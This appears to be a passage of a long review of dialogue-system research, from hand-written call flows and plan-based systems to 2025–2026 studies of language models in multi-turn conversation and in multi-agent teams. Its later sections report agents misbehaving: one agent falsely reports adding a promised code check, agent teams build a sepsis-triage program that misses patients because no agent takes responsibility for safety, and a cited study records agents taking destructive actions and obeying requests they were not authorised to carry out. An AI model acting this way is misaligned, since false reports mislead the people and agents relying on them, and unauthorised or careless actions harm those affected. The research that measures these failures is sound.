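Pieraccini had helped to introduce learned dialogue policies, with Levin and Eckert, so he knew the alternative. The principle does not rule out every learned policy. NJFun's final policy had a fixed action for each state, so a client could have read it as a table. A client would have found it much harder to approve a system that tracked beliefs, because its behaviour depended on probabilities that could take any value. Systems that reasoned about goals were similarly hard to approve, and they also needed specialists whom few companies could afford.

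When companies did adopt statistical methods, they often put them inside a call flow. A computer help desk might ask callers whether their problem concerned hardware, software or networking, but most couldn't tell. Designers replaced the menu with an open question and used a statistical classifier to sort the reply into one of a fixed set of categories. The rest of the call still followed a path designed by hand.

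VoiceXML, an industry-standard language for writing telephone services, appeared in 2000 and also kept the older design, with a form-filling procedure much like the one in GUS. Even these simple systems spread slowly. In 2005, only about 5% of the lines on automated telephone services in the United States could handle speech.

### Performance, money or data?

The better performance of statistical methods accounts well for their adoption in speech recognition, and the results from Verbmobil suggest the same for translation. It does not explain the decline of planning in dialogue research, which was well under way before there was a learned dialogue policy to compare planners with. The learned policy in NJFun, which was tested with real callers, did not clearly beat a good hand-written one. Performance helps to explain why companies chose call flows over planners, but that was a choice between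 two kinds of hand-written system.

Funding and measurement explain more about what researchers chose to study. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Kenneth Church, who wrote one of the influential statistical papers of 1988, recalls that artificial intelligence was short of money between 1987 and 1993. The field had struggled with very hard problems, so he and his colleagues offered simpler ones that gave reliable results, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, which he calls picking "low hanging fruit". This suited sponsors who wanted numerical results, and ATIS produced scores for single questions but not for conversations.

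But the rise in probabilistic papers began two years before the first ATIS test, and IBM had started more than a decade earlier. DARPA's preferences also can't explain what happened everywhere, since European governments funded spoken dialogue during the same period, first for flight and train enquiries in four languages and then for train timetables in three. Most of this work suited form-filling systems, and it did not restore general planning to its former prominence.

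Church gives the supply of data as perhaps the most immediate reason for the revival of statistical methods. In the early 1980s, researchers considered a collection of one million words large. By 1993, many laboratories had hundreds of millions of words, and computers had become fast enough to use them. More data and faster computers explain why ideas from the 1970s succeeded around 1990, but not why planners, which could also have used faster computers, lost out to call flows that learned nothing from data.

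Church also argued that the field swings between theory and data about every twenty years, which implied a return to theory in the 2010s. He admitted he had drawn this swing to make a point and had not fitted it to data. The forecast failed because neural networks took the field further towards learning from examples. His regret about the 1990s is better founded. He and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table", and he thought their success had left little room for anyone else.

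The best explanation for the order of events is probably how easily researchers could reuse their data. A recorded sentence can train or test any speech recogniser, and a transcribed question can train or test any program that interprets questions. A recorded conversation is much less useful to a system that would have asked something different. Researchers working on dialogue management therefore had no ready supply of training data and no easy way to test their systems. Levin and her colleagues had to simulate their users, and NJFun's builders had to collect new calls.

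Companies with working telephone services had a steady supply of callers, so a shortage of conversations can't explain why they kept using rules. They also had clients who wanted to know in advance what the system would say.

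## What did the dialogue researchers say should be kept, and were they right?

Church regretted that data had crowded out theory, though he had been on the statistical side himself. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers who had built rule-based systems argued that learned systems still needed something from the older work, such as explicit plans or hand-written knowledge. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so what has happened since is a fair test of their advice.

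### Did students' rules beat the big models?

In his 2021 lecture, Allen said the field was in a "relative dark age of theory" and possibly a golden age of performance. He thought most researchers were trying to raise scores without asking how conversation works. He also objected that learned systems were opaque. If one gave a bad response, its builders had no clear way to fix it except to add training data and hope that it helped.

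Allen didn't think the learned systems were even winning on performance. His evidence was the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams whose programs chatted with the public about popular topics:

| | Average conversation | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 2020 winner, Emory University | 7 min 37 s | 3.8 |
| 2021 winner, Czech Technical University | 14 min 14 s | 3.28 |

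Both winners controlled the conversation with rules. Allen concluded that enormous language models could not beat a group of dedicated students.

This was weaker evidence than he suggested. Neither winner reached the target, and the one that kept people talking longer got the lower rating. The largest companies' own models weren't competing. The winners also used learned components to recognise names and topics, answer questions and judge the user's mood. The results show that hand-written control was still competitive in 2021, but not that it would remain competitive.

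The computer scientist Richard Sutton had drawn the opposite lesson in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later limits their progress, and that general methods that can use ever more computation work better in the long run. His examples included chess, Go and DARPA's speech recognition project of the 1970s.

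On performance, Sutton has been right so far. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, point out that conversational programs used to be specialised systems with language models as components, like Allen's prizewinners. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT now hold the conversation themselves. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 97% of tasks right when instructed in plain English to write short programs, query databases and operate other software. No rule-based system of the 1990s attempted such a range of tasks. But this score is for instructions that contained everything the model needed.

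### When the details arrive one at a time

People often leave out details and add them later. To test how models cope with this, Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the numbers come in later messages. Each conversation ran as follows:

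1. A language model playing the user sends the first piece.
2. The model under test replies however it likes. Nobody has told it that more information is coming.
3. If the reply contains a full answer, a program scores it, and a correct answer ends the conversation.
4. Otherwise the simulated user sends whichever piece fits best, until none are left.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times. For comparison, they also gave the models the original instruction and a single message listing all the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, scored as follows:

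| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

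The first four rows give the percentage correct, and the last two give quality scores out of 100. Spreading the pieces of the instruction over a conversation made all 15 models do worse on all six tasks, by an average of 39%. The middle column shows that splitting up the instruction did little harm in itself.

The models could mostly still do the tasks. Their best runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the rest, so extra computation when answering was not enough to solve the problem.

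Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then keep relying on their wrong answers. If a model is given Jay's target and speed but not the melting rate, it will answer three hours instead of the correct five. GUS avoided this mistake in 1977 by asking about empty slots first, which it could do only because its builders had listed the slots. A general-purpose model has to recognize without such a list that information is missing.

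The test was artificial in ways that could overstate or understate the problem. It split instructions as finely as possible, which few users would do, although with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting them in two was enough to cause the problem. The simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually, which real users may not. But it only supplied the next piece, while a real user might have pointed out a wrong answer.

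The 15 models are old by now, but in May 2026 *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reported that even frontier models still had the problem. The paper also describes a way to train it out of smaller models. One copy of a model sees all the information in a single message. Another copy sees the same information spread over several turns and is trained to respond more like the first. After this training, models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

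Laban and Hayashi had blamed unreliable models, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them. Perrault and Allen would have recognised this as their own subject. The dispute also supports Allen's complaint about theory, because researchers discovered the problem by measuring it and still disagreed about its cause nine months later.

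### Does collaboration need a planner?

Philip Cohen, who had helped turn speech acts into plan operators in the 1970s, argued in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) that neural chatbots could imitate a dialogue but not take part in one. One chatbot said it was a lawyer and then, when asked what it did, said it was a doctor. In his view, taking part requires intentions. A speaker who fails to achieve something tries another way, but these chatbots weren't trying to achieve anything.

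He thought slot-filling systems were too limited as well, and gave the example of a restaurant booking. The program asks what time the user wants to eat, and she asks for the earliest time available. It offers 6 pm, she says that's too early, it suggests 7, and she agrees. A typical slot-filling system expects the user to supply the time, but here she and the program settle on one together. Such systems also had trouble with answers like "not before 7pm", which give a condition instead of a value. Training them with simulated users didn't help, because the simulated users never gave such answers.

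Cohen proposed using a neural network to translate each sentence into a logical formula, and giving the formula to a planner that reasons about beliefs and goals. Cohen (2020) made the same proposal in a second paper with the same title. With Lucian Galescu, he then built such a system at the company Openstream. Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, give a sample dialogue that begins when a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby:

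1. Eva infers that the user wants to go to one and be vaccinated. It names a pharmacy and gives the route. If it puts the probability of this goal below 0.6, it checks with the user.
2. The plan would fail if the pharmacy had no vaccine, so Eva asks the pharmacy.
3. It would also fail if the user weren't eligible, so Eva asks for the user's age. The user wants to know why.
4. Eva finds the goal that led to the question and explains that it has to determine whether the user is eligible. Then it asks again.
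5. When Eva asks for a date, the user says, "Monday the earliest time available". Eva finds that this is 9 am and books it.

Steps 2 and 3 are what Allen's railway clerk did when it looked for obstacles in a passenger's plan. The main additions are speech, a learned parser, and the ability to ask a third party and explain itself. The explanation in step 4 comes from the plan that produced the question. A language model can also give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason as more text, and the reason may not be what led to the question.

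The dialogue shows that the method can work in real time, but not how often a member of the public would get an appointment. In his talk *Back to the Future for Dialogue Systems*, Cohen called his system an "existence proof", which is about right. Cohen, Galescu and Shvo have continued the work in *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems* (2025).

Allen's group, by then at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, worked on the problem of having to rebuild a dialogue system for every new subject. Galescu, Teng and colleagues (2018), in *Cogent*, describe a toolkit that handles the language and the negotiation of shared goals. A developer adds a program that knows the subject. Suppose the user proposes building a tower of five blue blocks:

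1. Cogent asks the subject program whether it can commit to this goal.
2. The subject program accepts, rejects or reports that it doesn't understand. If it has only four blue blocks, it can reject the goal, give the reason and suggest a smaller tower.
3. If the user agrees to the smaller tower, it becomes a shared goal, and the subject program has to pursue it.

People built six prototypes with Cogent, and five of the prototypes came from outside the group that wrote it. One answered biologists' questions about genes and proteins, another helped a composer edit a score, and another made animated stories. This is better evidence of reuse than most of the 1990s toolkits had. However, the biology and music systems needed Cogent's builders to add vocabulary, and Galescu and colleagues report no trial of how well any of the six worked for users.

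*Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, by Allen, Teng and Galescu, describes a later system that also made part of the subject program reusable. In their example, an analyst asks, "Can you analyze food insecurity in Sudan next year." The system proposes looking at child malnutrition, links existing simulations of crops, trade and food supply, and estimates what would happen in an El Niño year. This system was also a prototype, and the paper reports no trial with analysts.

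The system interprets indirect requests by starting from their wording, as Hinkelman and Allen's prototype had in 1989. Allen, one of the inventors of plan-based interpretation, had thus decided that convention should come first for everyday indirect requests. He and his colleagues gave the system just under a hundred hand-written rules for common phrasings, and said this was consistent with psychological research on how people process such sentences.

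Cohen's criticism of slot filling has held up, since the general-purpose models that overtook it don't depend on a fixed list of slots. His idea of combining a learned translator with exact reasoning has also done well in one area, database search, where a language model translates the user's words into a formal query and the database does the counting and comparing.

His claim that collaboration needs an explicit planner looks weaker. He wanted a planner partly to combine details from several turns, and Chen and colleagues got models to do this almost perfectly without one. But that is only part of collaboration. In these experiments the user eventually stated every requirement, so a model never had to infer that someone asking about a vaccination centre would need an appointment, or that the pharmacy might have run out. Laban and Hayashi didn't set out to test indirect requests either,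 and they didn't compare the language models with a planner. No one has yet tested whether a planner would do better at any of this.

### Purpose and structure

In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, Barbara Grosz made the more modest claim that conversations have purposes and structure whatever method a system uses, and that builders who ignore this make worse systems. Her example was a phone assistant that could list 16 nearby petrol stations. When the user asked, "Which ones are open?", it offered to search the web for those words.

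People can rely on context over much longer stretches of conversation. In some of the dialogues Grosz collected in the 1970s, an expert told an apprentice to assemble an air compressor and, half an hour later, said, "Plug it in." Nobody had mentioned the compressor in between, but the apprentices knew what "it" meant, because the whole job had been about the compressor.

Grosz expected long conversations to be harder than short ones, and open subjects harder than narrow ones. The first prediction held in Laban and Hayashi's test. The second is less accurate now, because the same models could handle programming, arithmetic and summaries without anyone adapting them to each subject.

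One of their further experiments bears on her point about structure. They reminded two models of what the user had already said, either in every message or once at the end. The scores are averages for the first four tasks:

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece at a time | With reminders in every message | With one summary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
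| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The reminders helped even though they only repeated information that was still in the model's input. Walker's simulated agents similarly benefited from hearing information they already had. But even a full summary at the end recovered only about half of the loss. The model's own wrong answers were also still in the conversation, which may explain some of the remaining loss. In Grosz and Sidner's theory, a finished segment comes off the stack and stops affecting what follows, whereas a language model receives the whole transcript and has to learn what to disregard.

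This supports Grosz's description of conversation, but it doesn't show that builders have to program the structure in, because Chen and colleagues' models improved through training alone. Grosz had left the method open and asked how to combine the older principles with learning from data.

She also derived from SharedPlans the rule that no dialogue system should commit to something it knows it can't do. BlenderBot broke this rule when it agreed to sing. The experiments on split instructions don't test the rule, because the model could attempt every task in them.

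The idea of grounding has survived mainly as a way of measuring conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) sorts messages between people and language models into acts such as acknowledging, clarifying, repairing and reformulating, much like the acts in Traum's rules. It provides 1,740 test tasks, about three quarters of which call for some kind of grounding. Researchers now use these categories to check whether a model seeks and gives evidence of understanding, whereas Traum used them to track the state of the conversation in a program.

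### Does someone still have to write the knowledge down?

In *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022) defended knowledge engineering, the most demanding part of the older approach. They thought learning from text handles words, not meanings, and that improving one application after another would never produce understanding. They compared this to trying to get a skyscraper by piling up more steel, concrete and glass.

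McShane and colleagues give the example "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken." A reader accepts "the filter" without an introduction because pools have filters. A collection of texts might contain this pairing once or not at all, and knowing it would not help a system interpret "the icing" in a sentence about cake. They therefore wanted people to write down that pools have filters and cakes have icing. Their system, OntoAgent, had descriptions of about 9,000 concepts. It also had "scriptlets", small pieces of knowledge about what normally happens next, for instance that a yes/no question leads to an answer, a shrug or a request for clarification.

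Scriptlets were a sensible response to an old problem, because an agent could use one without knowing everything about the situation. Without a full script for building a house, it could still predict that someone who picks up a hammer will hit a nail. But McShane and colleagues report no test of OntoAgent, and their prediction about learned systems has fared badly. Solving the snowball problem requires knowing that a melted snowball no longer counts towards the 60. Nobody hand-coded this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved 90% of such problems when it had all the details. Test scores can't settle whether that amounts to understanding, but hand-written knowledge is evidently not necessary for this performance.

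Some of their criticism also applied to learning from labelled examples, which soon mattered less. They pointed out that people can reliably label only simple features of language, such as the 42 dialogue acts in Switchboard. This seriously limits systems that need a label for every example, but language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. McShane and colleagues had also complained that Traum's model of grounding offered no automatic way to tell which act an utterance performs. The classifier in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a language model with a few examples in its instructions, now does this fairly well. In 30 test conversations it averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no wrong labels and no missed ones, although the test included only four acknowledgements and seven clarifications.

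People still write some knowledge down. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, a model that had to query a database received a description of its tables, and one that had to operate other software received a list of the available commands. Eva needed a description of the actions in its subject area. These descriptions do part of what the old plan operators did, specifying what the program can do and what information each action needs. But they cover only the system at hand, not the general knowledge of pools, cakes and snowballs that McShane and colleagues expected people to supply.

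## What did the work on teams and animated characters leave to learned systems?

Developers now often split a job among several language models, each working as an agent that can edit files, run programs and message the others. But these models were trained mostly to work for a single user. Barbara Grosz argued in 1996, and again in 2018, that capabilities for collaboration can't be patched onto a finished system and have to be part of its design from the start.

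Software can draw on SharedPlans without including a full planner. Grosz's group worked with Stanford paediatricians to improve information sharing among the 12 to 15 people who look after a child with complex health problems. Nobody is in charge of such a team, and its members know little about each other's plans. The group therefore used SharedPlans to list what the software should support, such as agreeing on a general approach and revising it over time.

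### Two agents editing one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's changes. Evaluation software then merged their work and tested both features.

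Pairs using OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps, but pairs that could send them did not do significantly better than pairs that couldn't.

The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When the first message contained a plan, the changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But in one failed task, the agents divided up the lines correctly without ever discussing what values their code should use. In SharedPlans terms, they had agreed on who would do which part but not on a recipe.

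Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announces a change, and the other carries on as if it won't happen |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised |
| Communication | 26% | One agent asks, "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no reply |

In one of the commitment failures, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. Its partner relied on the report, but the merged code didn't contain the check.

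The duty to tell in joint intentions theory would not have prevented this, because the agent did report back, but its report was wrong. Grosz's rule that an agent must not commit to what it knows it can't do would not have helped either, since the agent could presumably have added the check. Both rules depend on an agent keeping an accurate record of what it has done and what it can do.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now more than a year old. The problem also appears outside programming. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) found that models able to solve mazes alone did worse when they had to solve them in pairs.

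Some newer models coordinate without being asked. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a shared store of notes but did not know that other agents existed. They read another agent's entry in 213 of the 215 runs in which a list showed them one. They were less reliable at writing notes, and cooperation still depended on a detail of the design. Without a routine instruction about workflow, three quarters of the agents running GPT-6 Astra never recorded their own result after finding the store empty.

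### A safety problem outside everyone's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied problems that belong to a whole system rather than to any one agent's part of it. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

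No program could meet both the detection target and the cost limit. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the detection target. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445, which exceeded the limit. The agents therefore had to either miss more cases or spend more money.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview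 had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how safely a team of its copies would work.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The table gives the improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. If those three behaviours explain an improvement, little of it should remain in the last column.

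| Arrangement | Improvement | Left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system had to do. The document barely affected whether agents tested the program, so it probably just made them more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

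The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

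These results support half of Grosz's lesson. Capable agents that could communicate didn't reliably organise their own collaboration, so someone had to design it. But this design looks a lot like patching collaboration on, because adding a few instructions to finished models was often enough to bring a team back to the level of a single agent.

The sepsis task could also have tested Grosz's rule about commitments. An agent that realised it could not meet both targets should have said so before accepting them. The published scores show only which target the agents favoured, so we can't tell how often agents did this.

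Having a safety lead resembles the SharedPlans requirement that a team agree on who does which part. But Srinivasan and colleagues drew on psychological studies of bystanders and research into the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and did not cite SharedPlans or joint intentions.

### Getting robots to share what they know

In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three simulated robots that had to decide whether an action was safe. In one example, the robots must decide whether to serve a sandwich. One robot knows that fruit with black spots is spoiled, but only another can see the tomato. When the robots discuss freely, the first never mentions the rule, and the team serves the sandwich.

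The main difficulty was often sharing information. In a living-room task where always refusing to act would have scored 50%, teams of robots using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna were right 55% of the time when each robot had only its own information, and 100% of the time when every robot had all of it.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues then imposed a procedure called HUDDLE:

1. Each robot asks about anything missing or unclear from its own point of view.
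2. It shares what it knows and then what it can see.
3. It marks each condition for acting safely as satisfied, failed or unknown.
4. The robots discuss these assessments and vote.
5. If a minority still wants to hold off, an optional last step lets it stop the action.

HUDDLE raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did almost as well without it in the household tasks, but it improved their results by 8 and 17 points in a harder hospital task. Each setting had only 12 cases, so the exact figures may not carry over to other situations. In an easier version of the hospital task, HUDDLE also increased how often robots using the other five models ignored information the team already had, from 28% to 55%, because there was more of it to sort through.

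In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that were not very good at cooperating. Other models were able to help their partners but tended not to, even though they lost nothing by helping and had been instructed to do so. For these models, a small reward for sharing worked better than explicit procedures.

HUDDLE specifies when to pass on information in a discussion, roughly as Tambe's rules did for helicopter pilots. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cite the older theories of teamwork, but they based their procedure on surgical checklists, flight crew training and the failures they had observed.

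### Did the new protocols come from the old ones?

Agents from different companies need a common message format, which KQML and FIPA ACL were meant to provide. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find and message each other.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that these designs respond directly to the failings of the older ones. FIPA's standards were complicated and did not fit the way the web works. Even agents that followed them needed further agreements to work together.

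The designers' own explanations are less specific. The specification of the Model Context Protocol credits the Language Server Protocol, a standard for programming tools, as an inspiration. Google lists reusing existing web standards as a principle of A2A. These explanations are consistent with a reaction against FIPA, but engineers who had never read FIPA's documents might have made the same choices.

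The influence is explicit in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends eight types of message for language-model agents, including "inform", "request" and "propose", and states that it draws on FIPA. Another type, "failure", reports that the sender could not do a task. Anna should have sent Sam this kind of message when she found she couldn't lead him home. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts what agents say in the game Among Us into kinds of speech act, but it uses speech act theory only to analyse the conversation, not to shape what the agents say.

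*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that the older languages required every agent to use the same predefined vocabulary, whereas language models let agents explain an unusual request in ordinary words. But ordinary words can be ambiguous. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a request to book a flight that is correctly formatted but that the receiving model still has to interpret. Like FIPA's language, the new protocols standardise the format of messages much more than their meaning.

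Munindar Singh's 1998 objection also still applies. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats that definitions based on belief and intention don't suit agents whose internal workings are hidden. His alternative, public commitments, is returning in some recent systems. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) mentions several, including one in which agents exchange certificates of their commitments. Khatua and colleagues recommend promises that a partner can check, for example by pasting in the exact definition of a function. Such a promise would have helped the agent that relied on the missing check at lines 100 to 104.

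### From rules for gesture to learned behaviour

Builders of animated characters also had to decide how much to write by hand. Justine Cassell, whose group built Rea, discussed this choice in a 2022 review she co-wrote, *Socio-conversational systems*. Rules make a theory of conversation explicit and work even with little data, but they take a long time to write and may suit only one subject.

Her own work on gaze had combined rules with data. In recorded conversations, speakers always looked at the listener when they introduced something new within two words of the end of a turn, and the researchers could then make this a rule.

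A model that learns directly from conversations needs neither the rules nor the labels, so its developers can use far more data. But they lose control over its strategy. They can't easily make it show sympathy when a user is upset, or keep it from doing so all the time. According to the review, socially oriented systems that learned the whole process this way existed only in text in 2022.

Other models learned to move a character's body from recordings of people talking. In the GENEA Challenge of 2022, a shared test of such models, viewers judged separately how human the movement looked and how well it fitted the speech. Some of the generated movement looked more human than the recordings, but all of it fitted the speech much less well than they did. Gilbert, the animated bank teller of 1994, drew a rectangle as he said the word "check" because a person had put that gesture in his dictionary.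 A model can learn to produce smooth movement without learning which gestures go with which words.

Cassell and her co-authors recommended combining the two approaches. For example, a neural network could propose several useful replies, and a second step could rank them by how well they suited the social situation. They also wanted systems to measure rapport as it develops. Researchers had measured it in recorded conversations by rating 30-second stretches, but most systems still made remarks meant to build rapport without checking whether they did. Rea's small talk had the same weakness. Some people also don't want small talk at all. When a conversational system was tried at the World Economic Forum, some world leaders wanted only information.

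### Fixed recordings and short encounters

In their survey of socially capable AI, Mathur and colleagues also found that learned systems dealt with only a narrow part of social life. Researchers typically trained a model to predict a label, such as an emotion, from a fixed set of recordings. They combined several annotators' judgements into one "correct" answer, even though people often disagree about whether a conversation is tense or friendly. Most studies covered a moment or a short encounter, and few covered days or years. Mathur and colleagues based this assessment on a selection of representative papers, not on a count of all 3,257 they had collected.

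The team studies of 2026 have moved from fixed recordings to interactions in which each agent's actions change what the others have to deal with. Most of these interactions are still short. CooperBench allowed each agent 100 actions, and the robots normally had ten rounds of discussion. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a longer study from 2026, in which Natalie Shapira and others spent several weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory. They recorded destructive actions and cases of agents complying with requests they weren't authorised to carry out. None of these studies tested whether an animated character could maintain a relationship with a person for several weeks.
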